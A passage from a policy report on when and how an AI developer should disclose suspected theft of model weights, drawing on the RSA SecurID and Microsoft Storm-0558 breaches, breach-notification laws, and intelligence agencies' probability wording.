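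The developer can use its own copy of the model to search widely used software for flaws and disclose them privately to vendors, as the NSA reportedly did with Microsoft. It doesn't have to allege a theft to do this, so it could start while the evidence is too weak for a formal notice. But vendors who don't know the reason may give the reports low priority, and their customers may be slow to install the fixes, as many of Microsoft's were in 2017. Once the evidence is strong enough for a notice, the developer should also tell vendors that someone else may be running the same search.

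## Stolen authentication secrets at RSA and Microsoft

FireEye told its customers which tools it had lost and how to recognise them. RSA, another American security company, told its customers much less about a theft it disclosed in March 2011. Companies and government agencies around the world used RSA's devices to protect their logins, and RSA didn't say whether the thief could now imitate those devices. In 2023, Microsoft could prove that an intruder held one of its secret keys, but its published account of how the intruder got the key went well beyond its evidence.

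### How RSA's login tokens worked

A SecurID token is a key fob, card or phone app that shows a regularly changing code. An employee logs in by typing the current code, usually with a personal PIN.

The token calculates each code from the time and a seed, a secret 128-bit number unique to that token. The employer's login server holds the same seed, repeats the calculation and checks that the codes match. Sophos' *RSA compromise*, an analysis by SecureWorks, which Sophos later bought, points out that a correct code shows only that someone knows the seed and RSA's method. Many of RSA's partners knew the method, so the system's security depended on keeping the seeds secret. Anyone with a copy of a seed could produce the same codes on an ordinary computer.

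An attacker with stolen seeds would still have to work out which seed belonged to which user, and would usually need the user's PIN too. But SecureWorks warned that seeing a few of a user's codes might be enough to identify the seed. A token's seed is permanent, as Channel Insider's *RSA to Reissue SecurID Tokens* explains, so customers would need new tokens.

### The March letter

On 17 March 2011, RSA published an open letter from its executive chairman, Art Coviello, and sent a note to its customers. Its parent company, EMC (2011), attached both to a securities filing. Coviello wrote that a sophisticated attacker had extracted "certain information" from RSA's systems, some of it related to SecurID. RSA was confident that the attacker couldn't use the information for "a successful direct attack" on SecurID customers, but thought it could weaken SecurID's protection "as part of a broader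 attack".

Neither document mentions seeds. A second note to customers included the question, "Have my SecurID token records been taken?" Carr (2011) observes in *Breach of Trust*, a blog post criticising RSA's statements, that RSA never answered yes or no. RSA replied that an attacker would also need information that only customers held.

That reply was probably true, but it would have been true even if the thief had every seed RSA ever made, since the thief would still have needed users' names and PINs. Customers therefore had to interpret the wording themselves, and its vagueness didn't stop people from assuming the worst. Securology (2011), a security blog, told customers to assume the thief had the seeds. Carr concluded that the attackers had taken everything about SecurID except what customers held. Carr's conclusion doesn't follow, because RSA's wording was also consistent with a much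 smaller theft.

### What customers could do

RSA urged "immediate action" and listed nine measures, such as enforcing strong passwords, installing updates and teaching employees to avoid suspicious emails. SecureWorks complained that these were ordinary good practice and didn't address any new risk. This is a little harsh, because RSA also told customers to check whether their help desks were giving away useful information, and an attacker who held the seeds might well have phoned a help desk to get the rest of the information they needed.

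SecureWorks gave better advice with the same facts. It listed six kinds of information the thief might have, from the seeds to the source code of the login server, and advised customers to assume the worst until RSA gave more detail. It also told them to watch for signs such as repeated failed logins, logins from unusual places and one account logged in twice at the same time. RSA could have given this advice without confirming anything about seeds.

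The expensive decision was whether to replace the tokens. Suppose replacing them would cost a company $200,000 and prevent $1 million in expected losses if the thief had its seeds. Under the cost-loss rule, the company should replace them if it puts the chance that the thief has its seeds above 20%. A company that puts the chance at 50% will spend the $200,000. If RSA had told it whether its seeds were stolen, it would have spent the money only half the time, or $100,000 on average, so RSA's silence costs it an average of $100,000. A company that trusts RSA's reassurance and puts the chance at 10% will keep its tokens, and will face the $1 million in expected losses if its seeds were stolen.

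### Lockheed Martin and the replacement offer

In May 2011, hackers attacked Lockheed Martin, one of the largest American defence contractors. On 2 June, RSA confirmed that the hackers had used information stolen from it in March. Lockheed said it had stopped the attack.

Coviello wrote to customers again on 6 June, in a letter reprinted in Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks* (2011). RSA offered new tokens to customers who mainly used them to protect corporate networks and intellectual property, but offered banks and others with large numbers of consumers extra checks on risky logins instead. Coviello then told The Wall Street Journal that RSA would replace tokens for "virtually every customer we have", according to eWeek's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack*. About 40 million tokens were in use.

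RSA had previously called replacements unnecessary. IAPP's *Admission comes too late, some say* (2011), which summarises a New York Times report, quotes a chief technology officer who thought customers had pushed RSA into the offer: "They came around, but they came around late." RSA still didn't say in its second letter what the thief had taken. Two days later, Schwartz (2011) found in *Schwartz On Security* that many customers still didn't understand their risk.

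The June letter also revealed that RSA had already been helping government agencies and defence companies replace their tokens quickly, because it believed the thief wanted defence secrets. Helping the most likely targets first made sense, but RSA hadn't shared its view of the motive in the March letter, when everyone else could have used it. With that information, a small supplier of aircraft parts could have decided to pay for new tokens in the spring, while a chain of clinics might have decided to wait.

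EMC spent $66 million on new tokens and transaction monitoring, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EMC spends $66 million to clean up RSA SecureID*. In March it had told investors that it didn't expect the theft to have a material effect on its results. RSA had a financial reason to avoid saying that its tokens were unsafe, much as Larkfield would have a reason to undercount other people's losses, though nothing in RSA's statements shows that cost determined the wording. The vagueness also put RSA's business at risk. eWeek quotes one adviser who had heard that morning from four customers wanting to switch to another product.

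Coviello defended RSA's conduct before a congressional committee in October. In *Written Testimony* (2011), he said RSA had contacted thousands of customers and worked with federal agencies and industry groups to spread its advice. He said he knew of only one attack on another organisation that had involved the stolen information, and that it had failed. This suggests that RSA's customers were less exposed than its critics feared, but the evidence isn't strong, because a company that lost secrets to a forged code might not notice, or might not tell RSA. Carr cites reports of an internal email at L-3 Communications, another defence contractor, about an attack using duplicate SecurID tokens.

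### Would detail have helped the thief?

RSA gave no reason for its vagueness in the March letter or note. The obvious defence is that details help the attacker. A thief who grabs thousands of files may not know which ones matter. A public statement that the seeds were missing would show the thief what to look for and how much the investigators had worked out.

RSA's own account of the thief makes this defence hard to accept. In June, Coviello said the attacker had probably set out to steal security information to use against defence companies. An attacker with that aim would already have known what a seed was. Disclosure would have told other criminals that the seeds had been stolen, but they couldn't have exploited this without a copy of the seeds. Securosis, a security research firm, made a similar point in March, when it questioned why RSA wasn't "simply telling us what they lost".

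Publishing instructions for finishing the attack would have been more dangerous than confirming that the seeds had been stolen. Yet RSA did tell customers, in general terms, how an attacker might finish it. In the questions and answers that Securology quotes, RSA said attackers would try to collect the missing details about tokens, users and PINs, often by deceiving employees and help desks. RSA was right to explain this, because customers needed to know it. But if RSA thought it safe to describe the rest of the attack, it's hard to see what it gained by refusing to say whether the thief already had the seeds.

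### How Microsoft knew its key was stolen

The group that stole Microsoft's key may also have attacked RSA. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that researchers link the RSA theft to Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a hacking group tied to China. The Board was a panel of US officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

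When someone signs in to an email account, Microsoft's identity system issues an authentication token. Unlike RSA's tokens, this is a piece of data. The identity system signs it with a secret key, and the mail server lets in anyone whose token has a valid signature. Anyone with the key can therefore forge a token for any account it covers. Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire in March 2021. Because of a separate flaw, tokens forged with this key also gave access to the mailboxes of businesses and governments.

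The US State Department was the first to notice the intrusion. On 15 June 2023, its security staff saw unusual access to its email, and the next day an alert they had designed went off several times. The alert had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, so they rated it a moderate event, but they still contacted Microsoft that day. By reporting a weak signal privately, they uncovered a theft that Microsoft had missed. They could detect the access only because the department paid for a premium service that recorded each time someone opened a mailbox item.

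Microsoft first assumed that the intruder had stolen a password or compromised someone's device. On 26 June, its investigators found that the intruder's tokens carried the signature of the 2016 key, although Microsoft's identity system hadn't issued them. By the end of the next day, Microsoft was highly confident that the intruder had forged the tokens with a stolen key. Such a signature is practically impossible to produce without the key, so the forged tokens were close to proof of theft, but they didn't show when or how the key had left Microsoft.

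### What Microsoft didn't know

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, including that an insider had stolen the key while Microsoft was creating it and that an attacker had used a quantum computer to break the encryption. Teams tried to prove or rule out each one, but nine months later they still didn't know how Storm-0558 had got the key. Microsoft no longer had logs that could have shown how. The Board recommended that cloud companies keep access records for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterwards, or ten years for some of the most valuable records. An AI developer could keep records of access to its weights for the same periods.

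The extent of the intrusion was easier to establish. Once Microsoft cancelled the key, nobody had a legitimate reason to use it, so every further attempt to do so helped investigators trace the intruder. Microsoft eventually counted 22 affected organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the intruder downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

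Microsoft's early reports understated the intrusion, however. Microsoft told the Commerce Department that the intruder had taken the department's data on 21 June, but logs later showed access from 6 June. Microsoft also reported three affected accounts to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), then found more. The operation may have begun before the official start date of 15 May, because the usual logs went back only 30 days. The Board also couldn't rule out that the intruder had taken other keys.

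### Sharing an uncertain diagnosis

Microsoft was slow to contact CISA because it didn't yet know the cause and wanted to be more certain before sharing data. CISA, which was already helping the State Department, eventually approached Microsoft.

Based on Microsoft's first advice, the NCSC suspected that the intruder was stealing tokens from victims' devices, especially iPhones and iPads. It spent two days collecting as many of these devices as it could, but the theory turned out to be wrong.

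Two days of collecting phones is a modest effort for investigating a plausible theory, so it isn't a good reason to delay a warning. The NCSC could have judged how much effort to put into it if it had known whether Microsoft had evidence of stolen tokens or was assuming the most common explanation. The Board recommended that cloud companies be open about what they don't know as well as what they do. It also wanted American cloud companies to report every incident they suspected was the work of a state-backed group, even if no law required it. Because suspicion is a low threshold, this reporting only works if companies are candid about how little they may know.

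Some of Microsoft's messages to individual victims failed because they looked like spam and people ignored them. Don Bacon, a member of Congress, received an email prompting him to change his password and thought it might be fraudulent, so he changed the password without using the link. A new password wouldn't have stopped an intruder who could forge tokens. He learned what had happened from the FBI about a month later. The FBI eventually contacted nearly every affected account holder it could identify. A developer warning a DNA manufacturer about stolen weights could face the same suspicion, so the two should agree in advance on a contact and a way to confirm that the message is real.

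### The crash-dump explanation

On 6 September 2023, Microsoft announced in *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) that it had concluded its technical investigation. The explanation centred on a crash dump, a snapshot of a program's memory that a computer saves when the program fails. Microsoft corrected the post on 12 March 2024. The table compares the two versions.

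| Step in the explanation | September 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The signing system crashed in April 2021 and left a crash dump | Presented as a finding | Not withdrawn |
| The dump contained the key | Presented as a finding | Microsoft has found no dump containing the key |
| Someone moved the dump to the corporate network | Presented as a finding and as standard practice | Microsoft's rules didn't forbid it at the time, so it could have happened |
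| The intruder took the key using an engineer's account | "The most probable mechanism", with no log to show it | Still part of the leading hypothesis |

Microsoft had evidence that Storm-0558 had compromised an engineer's account in 2021, but no direct evidence connecting that intrusion to the key. In the September post, it admitted that it was uncertain about the last step, but readers would have thought that investigators had found the key in the dump.

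An explanation with several uncertain steps is also less likely to be right than any one of them. If each of the four steps had an 80% chance of being right, given that the steps before it were right, the whole explanation would have a 41% chance. It could easily be the most probable of 46 hypotheses and still be more likely wrong than right. Readers therefore learn very little from "most probable" without a number or a comparison with the alternatives.

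Others had little choice but to rely on Microsoft's explanation, since only Microsoft could inspect its own systems. TechTarget's *How Storm 0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* said the key was in the debugging environment, the part of the network where engineers examine faults. *Storm-0558 Update*, from the cloud security company Wiz, called its diagram of the attack "estimated" but listed the crash dump on the debugging server as newly revealed information.

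### Six months to a correction

Microsoft told the Board in November 2023 that it had realised soon after publication that the post was inaccurate. It was considering an update but hadn't decided. When the Board asked again in writing, Microsoft replied that explaining its deliberations would reveal privileged legal advice. On 5 March 2024, it promised to update the post soon. The correction appeared a week later, 188 days after the original post and eight days before the date on the Board's report. The government published the report on 2 April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures* (2024).

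Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material". In the correction, it emphasised that the number of victims hadn't changed and that customers didn't need to do anything new. That was a fair answer for customers who only wanted to know which settings to change.

The Board disagreed because customers also had to decide how far to trust Microsoft's cloud. Unless Microsoft knew how the key had been taken, the intruder might still be able to use the same route. In September, Microsoft had listed the faults that its crash-dump explanation relied on and marked them as corrected. That list would have reassured customers much less if they had known that nobody had found the key in a crash dump.

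The continuing investigation doesn't explain the delay very well. Microsoft needed more time to discover how the key was stolen, but it could have announced in September, while still investigating, that it hadn't found the crash dump.

### Wording and correcting a notice about weights

Software vendors who hear from Larkfield will first want to know which model the thief may have and whether the copy is complete. Larkfield should answer both questions or say it doesn't know. Naming the model would tell the thief almost nothing, since the thief can see which files are on the disk. Larkfield should be more careful with its test results, because a list of the attacks the model is best at could save the thief weeks of experiments. It can send each result privately to the vendor whose product is at risk.

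The notice should also label any inferences about how the theft happened. For example, if it suggests that an intruder used the engineer's credential to copy the weights, it should add that nobody has found a log of the copying.

Suppose Larkfield notifies CISA on Wednesday, when the chance of theft is 47%, and learns on Friday that a scheduled program had used the engineer's credential. The login is no longer evidence of theft, so the chance falls back to 8%. That is below the 11% threshold that allows for leaks and lost trust, so Larkfield wouldn't have sent the notice if it had known. It should tell CISA on Friday, even though the forensic report is more than two weeks away. If Larkfield instead found a record of a one-terabyte transfer, which would raise the estimate, it should report that just as quickly. Microsoft put its correction at the top of the original web page, which helped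 new readers, but people who had read the page in September had no reason to go back to it. Larkfield should send its corrections to everyone who received the first notice.

Speed matters more for weights because the owner can't cancel them. After Microsoft cancelled its key, Storm-0558 almost immediately went back to phishing. RSA could make stolen seeds useless by replacing the tokens, although it took months to offer this to most customers. Larkfield can't make stolen weights useless, and it can protect its next model only if it closes the route the thief used. If that route is still unknown, the notice should warn that the same thief may come back for a stronger model.

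## How data-breach and cyber-incident laws treat suspicion

In June 2023, Microsoft was slow to contact CISA because it wanted to be more certain of its diagnosis. Breach-notification laws limit such delays by setting out what a company must do once it "suspects", "believes" or is "aware" that a breach has occurred, but none of the laws discussed here specifies a percentage probability for those words.

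Most of these laws protect people whose personal data a thief may have taken, and others protect services such as power and water. They don't protect defenders against a stolen model, and a developer that lost its weights could comply with all of them without warning any software vendor. But lawmakers had to answer two questions that Larkfield also faces: how long a company may investigate before telling anyone, and who bears the risk if the investigation proves nothing.

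### Suspicion and belief in Australia

Australian law separates the duty to investigate from the duty to notify. Section 26WH of the *Privacy Act 1988* (AustLII) requires an organisation with reasonable grounds to suspect a serious data breach to carry out a "reasonable and expeditious assessment" and take all reasonable steps to finish it within 30 days. *Act on your suspicions*, by the law firm Mallesons, explains that the organisation must notify the regulator and the affected people only when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach occurred, and must then do so "as soon as practicable".

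The High Court of Australia distinguished suspicion from belief in *George v Rockett* (1990), a case about a search warrant. It described suspicion as conjecture without proof, and belief as "an inclination of the mind towards assenting to, rather than rejecting, a proposition". The court gave no figure for belief, though its wording suggests "more likely than not", and it accepted that grounds for belief can leave something to conjecture. American courts sometimes accept less. In *Texas v. Brown* (1983), four Supreme Court justices wrote that police can have probable cause without showing that their belief is more likely true than false. A lawyer told that a theft is 47% likely could therefore argue either that it is reasonable to believe the theft happened or that it is not.

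The 30 days aren't a strict deadline, according to the law firm Allens (2018), but the regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), wants companies to treat them as a maximum. It is less clear when the 30 days start. Under the Act, they start on the day the company learns of reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. *Determining an 'eligible data breach'*, a guide by the law firm MinterEllison, instead counts from the day the company became aware of the incident, which could be earlier if the incident looked harmless at first.

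OAIC's *Preparing for the Notifiable Data Breaches scheme* (2020) responds to a company that asks what to do when it has no evidence that anyone accessed its data but can't rule it out. A company that suspects a notifiable breach must assess it, generally within 30 days. The response doesn't say what happens if the assessment is inconclusive. Under the Act, a company that completes a proper assessment without finding reasonable grounds to believe there was a breach has no duty to notify, so the people whose data may have been taken bear the remaining risk without knowing it.

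A company in Australia can stay silent if its assessment finds too little evidence of a breach, but only if the assessment was thorough. Hackers attacked a business owned by Australian Clinical Labs, a pathology company, in February 2022. Outside investigators found no evidence of stolen data. In June, the government's cyber security centre told the company that its data appeared to be on the dark web, and the company notified the regulator in July. The Federal Court later found that the company had relied on too limited an investigation. According to a compliance guide from Manegy, the court ordered the company to pay A$800,000 for failing to complete the assessment within 30 days, in addition to a separate penalty for late notice.

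### When a company is "aware" under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, requires a company to notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The company must tell the affected people directly only if the risk to them is likely to be high. The two kinds of notice have different thresholds, as do the confidential notice and the public alert in Larkfield's case.

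The EU's data protection regulators consider a company aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. The 72-hour notification period starts at that point. Before then, the company may briefly investigate whether a breach occurred. Uncertainty about how much harm will follow doesn't extend the deadline. The regulators' guidelines, as quoted in Wyrick Robbins' *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines*, state that a company needn't finish assessing the risk before it notifies. It can send what it knows and add the rest later.

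One weakness is that a company can delay its deadline by staying uncertain. The regulators expect it to start investigating as soon as possible and to have systems that can detect breaches. If it is slow to act and a breach did occur, they may treat the delay as a failure to notify, which carries a maximum fine of €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

It's still hard to say when awareness begins. Tavares, in *Comments on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, called the word "a bit vague" and asked whether a company must provide evidence of when it became aware or can simply state it. This matters because the company usually writes the only record of when its deadline began.

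Twitter and Ireland's data-protection regulator disagreed about when Twitter had become aware of a breach. A bug had made some users' private tweets public, and a researcher reported it to the American parent company in December 2018. The Irish subsidiary, which was legally responsible for European users' data, said it learned of the breach on 7 January 2019, and it notified the regulator the next day. The regulator decided that the subsidiary should have known by 3 January at the latest, because the parent's staff had already assessed the incident but failed to pass it on promptly. CookieLawInfo (2021), a seller of privacy software, reports that the regulator fined Twitter €450,000 for failing to notify it promptly and failing to document the breach. By the same reasoning, Larkfield would probably count as aware on Wednesday, when its security team knew, even if its lawyers didn't hear until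 Friday.

The regulators also require the owner of a lost USB stick to notify, even though it often can't tell whether anyone has read the files, because it has certainly lost control of the stick. This reasoning doesn't apply when files are copied, since the originals are still in place. But unauthorised access to personal data is a breach even if nobody copies the data, so a company can't stay silent just because it has no record of a transfer.

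### Missing logs in California and under the US health rule

In 2002, California passed the first US state breach-notification law. A company must tell residents whose unencrypted personal information "was, or is reasonably believed to have been, acquired by an unauthorized person". Since January 2026, companies have had 30 days from discovering a breach to notify residents, or longer if they need to work out its scope.

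The word "acquired" in California's rule makes evidence of copying more important than it is under the GDPR. An intruder can log in to a machine without taking anything, so a company would look for signs that the data was downloaded or used for fraud. If it kept few logs, it may find neither and conclude that it has no reasonable belief that the data was acquired. A company with better records might find the download and have to notify everyone affected. In doubtful cases, the rule can favour a company that keeps poor records, though its customers might still sue it for weak security.

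The federal rule for health records works the other way. If someone obtains or views patients' information without permission, the rule presumes a breach unless the hospital, insurer or other company demonstrates a "low probability" that the information was compromised. Its assessment must cover at least four factors:

- what the information was and how easily it could identify someone
- who used or received it
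- whether that person actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the company has reduced the risk

Before 2013, a company had to notify only if it judged that the breach posed a significant risk of harm. The Department of Health and Human Services replaced that test with the presumption, so a company that can't establish what happened, for example because its logs are missing, now has to notify.

A company also can't do much to delay the deadline for notifying patients by deliberately staying ignorant of a breach. It must notify them without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the breach. The 60 days begin on the first day it would have known about the breach with reasonable diligence, even if it learned later.

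The presumption applies only if someone has obtained, seen, used or disclosed the records without permission, so a strange reading on a monitor wouldn't be enough by itself. Under the department's 2016 guidance on ransomware, encrypting patient records counts as obtaining them, because the attackers have taken control of them. The hospital must then show a low probability of compromise.

### Larkfield under three laws

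Weights aren't patient records, so to test these laws on Larkfield we must also assume that it runs an online clinic with patients in Australia, Germany and the United States, and keeps their records on the same storage machines as the weights. We also assume that the records are as likely to have been copied as the weights, with a chance of 8% after Monday's alert and 47% after Wednesday's discovery of the login.

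On Monday, Larkfield probably doesn't have to notify anyone. The software update might explain the alert, which came from a different machine, and nobody has seen a sign of access to the records. Larkfield should still investigate promptly, because European regulators expect it to and a slow start could count against it later.

By Wednesday afternoon, Larkfield has ample grounds for suspicion under Australian law. Whether it has grounds for belief depends partly on the harm, because a breach is notifiable only if serious harm is likely. In the OAIC's guidance, "likely" means more probable than not, which is the closest any of these regimes comes to a percentage. If serious harm would follow only from copying, a 47% chance of copying falls just short. Larkfield would then have 30 days for its assessment, which would give the lawyers the delay they want, since the forensic report is due in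 21 days.

The GDPR probably wouldn't let Larkfield wait three weeks before the notification deadline starts to run. If the engineer confirms that the login wasn't theirs, Larkfield will find it hard to deny being reasonably certain of unauthorised access to the machines holding the records. It could still argue that logging in to a machine isn't the same as opening the files, but three weeks is too long to spend on that question. The safe course is to notify the German regulator by Saturday afternoon.

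Under the US health rule, an intruder's access to the records would be presumed to be a breach unless Larkfield could show a low probability that the records were compromised. A six-hour gap in the logs makes that almost impossible. Larkfield could perhaps justify waiting for the forensic report, but it would have to tell patients within 60 days.

| Law | Larkfield's likely duty on Wednesday | If the forensic report is inconclusive |
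|---|---|---|
| Australian Privacy Act | Assess the suspicion within 30 days | No notice if the chance of serious harm stays below 50% |
| GDPR | Notify the regulator by Saturday | Update the regulator |
| US health rule | Presume a breach if the intruder reached the records | Notify patients within 60 days |

The health rule is the strictest about missing evidence, but it has the longest deadline, which would be too long for stolen weights. At a 47% chance of theft, the earlier figures imply that a 3-day wait costs defenders an expected $5.6 million and a 30-day wait costs $56 million. After 50 days, the warning no longer has any benefit. A better rule for weights would combine the health rule's presumption of a breach with the GDPR's 72-hour deadline, or a shorter one.

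It would also need different recipients. The GDPR might apply to some weight thefts as it stands, because models can memorise personal data. European regulators concluded in 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous. But Larkfield's notice would go to a data protection authority, which would focus on the people in the training data and might not think to warn a water company. AI-specific laws, where they exist, are better suited to the danger from the model itself.

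### Early warnings and staged reports

Cyber-incident laws require less in the first report so that it arrives sooner. The EU's NIS2 directive covers sectors such as energy, water, health and cloud computing. A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, stating whether it suspects a malicious act. A fuller notice with an initial assessment is due within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notice. Notifying doesn't in itself increase the company's liability, so lawyers have one less reason to delay.

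The early warning can be vague about the cause, but it is due only once the company is aware that a significant incident has occurred. For cloud providers and some other digital businesses, the European Commission has said that being aware means having a reasonable degree of certainty after an initial assessment, much as under the GDPR. Staged reporting therefore helps more with uncertainty about an incident's details than with doubt about whether it happened.

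The Commission's 2024 rules for those digital businesses go further by counting an incident as significant if it could lead to the theft of trade secrets, even if it hasn't yet. An unpublished model's weights would almost certainly qualify as a trade secret. If Larkfield counted as a cloud provider in the EU, it might have to report the misused login within 24 hours, even without evidence that anyone had copied the weights. Whether selling access to a model makes a developer a cloud provider is debatable. The report would go to a national cyber agency, which is the right kind of recipient.

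The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require a covered company to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of when it "reasonably believes" the incident occurred, and to send updates when it learns something substantial. CISA wrote in its 2024 proposed rules that a company should usually need hours, not days, of preliminary analysis to form this belief, and that technical staff, rather than executives, would generally form it. Larkfield's head of security would be in a strong position under that reading, and waiting three weeks for a forensic report would be very hard to defend.

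The duty isn't yet in force. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, a year after CISA's legal deadline to finish it, and was still pending on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, so Larkfield's call on Wednesday evening would be voluntary.

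A voluntary report can still qualify for protection from public disclosure under an existing federal programme. Larkfield should ask for that protection before it sends anything in writing, because the risk of a leak accounts for much of the 11% threshold for a confidential notice. CISA's Chris Butera encouraged voluntary reports in November, saying that "one organization's detection is another's protection". A report of stolen weights would protect others in this way only if CISA passed the warning on.

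### Too many reports

Low thresholds and short deadlines produce some reports that regulators didn't need. Britain's data protection regulator was receiving about 500 calls a week on its breach-reporting line in September 2018, four months after the GDPR took effect. Its deputy commissioner, James Dipple-Johnstone, said roughly a third came from organisations that decided, after talking to the regulator's staff, that their breach didn't meet the threshold. The calls took up officials' time, but a short conversation kept those cases from becoming formal reports. A developer with a weak suspicion could likewise ring an agency before deciding whether to file a notice.

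Good figures on over-reporting are otherwise scarce. Some data protection authorities have acknowledged that it happens, according to LexBlog, which publishes lawyers' commentary. CookieLawInfo cites an analysis by the law firm Linklaters in which breach notifications rose by an average of 66% from the GDPR's first year. The increase might reflect reports of trivial breaches, or of serious ones that companies used to hide. In the US, companies and others who commented on the CIRCIA proposal feared that it would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). They may be right, though many of them had an interest in reporting less.

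Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, concluded in *Part 12 Notifiable Data Breaches scheme impact and effectiveness* that its scheme "generally strikes the right balance". Companies have 30 days to assess a suspected breach, which lets them dismiss many false suspicions before the regulator hears of them. The assessment may also hide some real breaches from the regulator and the victims, who would then be unable to object.

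In November 2025, the European Commission proposed cutting the number of breach notices companies must send under the GDPR. Companies currently have 72 hours to notify the regulator unless a breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" (LexBlog, 2025). Under the proposal, they would have 96 hours and would have to notify only if the breach was "likely to result in a high risk". A company that can't tell how dangerous a breach is must notify today, but under the proposal it often wouldn't have to.

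The EU's data protection regulators support both changes. The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, a statement from February 2026, says they would significantly reduce the burden on organisations without affecting the protection of personal data. Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB and EDPS Back Digital Omnibus Simplification But Warn of Data Protection* adds that companies would have more time to gather information. The Commission's presentation to member states, in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), also explains that smaller companies had asked for the extension and that it would help with weekends. Larkfield's deadline would still move only from Saturday to Sunday, which suggests that 96 hours doesn't fully solve the weekend problem.

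For weight theft, a higher risk threshold would work better than requiring stronger evidence that the theft happened. A higher threshold would exclude incidents that could do little harm even if they were real, while a suspected theft of Larkfield's strongest model would remain reportable because the possible harm is so large. Requiring stronger evidence would exclude the early warnings that defenders could use.

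None of this has changed the law so far, so the 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold still apply. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), a Spanish analysis published on 3 November, emphasises that no obligation has changed yet. EU governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

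Some of the burden comes from duplicate reports rather than unnecessary ones. The Commission's presentation cites a survey in which 82% of organisations had to notify more than one authority about a cyber incident, and 21% had to notify five. The Commission warns that this may discourage reporting. It therefore proposed a single EU portal, though national governments would prefer one in each country, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

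The Commission estimates that halving reporting costs would save the 160,000 organisations covered by NIS2 €41.5 million a year, or about €260 each. Even if the true figure were a hundred times higher, it would be trivial next to the harm from a stolen model, so the cost of paperwork is a poor reason for a developer not to report. Sparing the officials who have to read the notices is a better reason, but a regulator can limit their workload by asking for a short first report and saying which details can wait.

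## How intelligence agencies express uncertain judgments

Breach laws require a company to act when it "suspects" or "believes" something, but don't attach a probability to either word. In 1951, American intelligence officers discovered that their own words for likelihood had no agreed probabilities either. Their agencies now assign a range of percentages to each word for likelihood, and researchers have tested whether readers understand the words as intended. The ranges and tests can help a developer word a notice about stolen weights.

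### The "serious possibility" dispute

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw such estimates, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

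Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. They had all approved the same sentence, but their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance of an attack, so the phrase had hidden a disagreement among them as well as misleading readers.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix this by matching phrases to odds. They began with eleven phrases but decided that the evidence in intelligence work was too poor for such fine distinctions. Their final table had five:

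- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6 points
- probable: 75%, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5

They reserved "possible" for important matters whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned modifiers such as "serious" and "distinct". By this rule, Larkfield shouldn't write "possible theft" in its notice if it has worked out a probability.

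Some of Kent's colleagues thought the table gave language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers would miss the exact meaning however carefully writers chose their words. Kent admitted this was true and deplored it. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* partly supported both sides, because it found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about many other expressions.

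### The American and British scales

The agencies didn't adopt Kent's table at the time, but a similar scale is now compulsory. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees all US intelligence agencies, sets seven probability bands for them in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015). Britain's equivalent is the probability yardstick in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

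| US term | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% | Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
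| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to under 100% |

The British ranges have gaps between them, and Larkfield's Monday estimate of 8% falls into one. A British analyst would have to round it up to "highly unlikely" or down to "remote chance". Wednesday's 47% is a "roughly even chance" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, though the British phrase sounds less probable.

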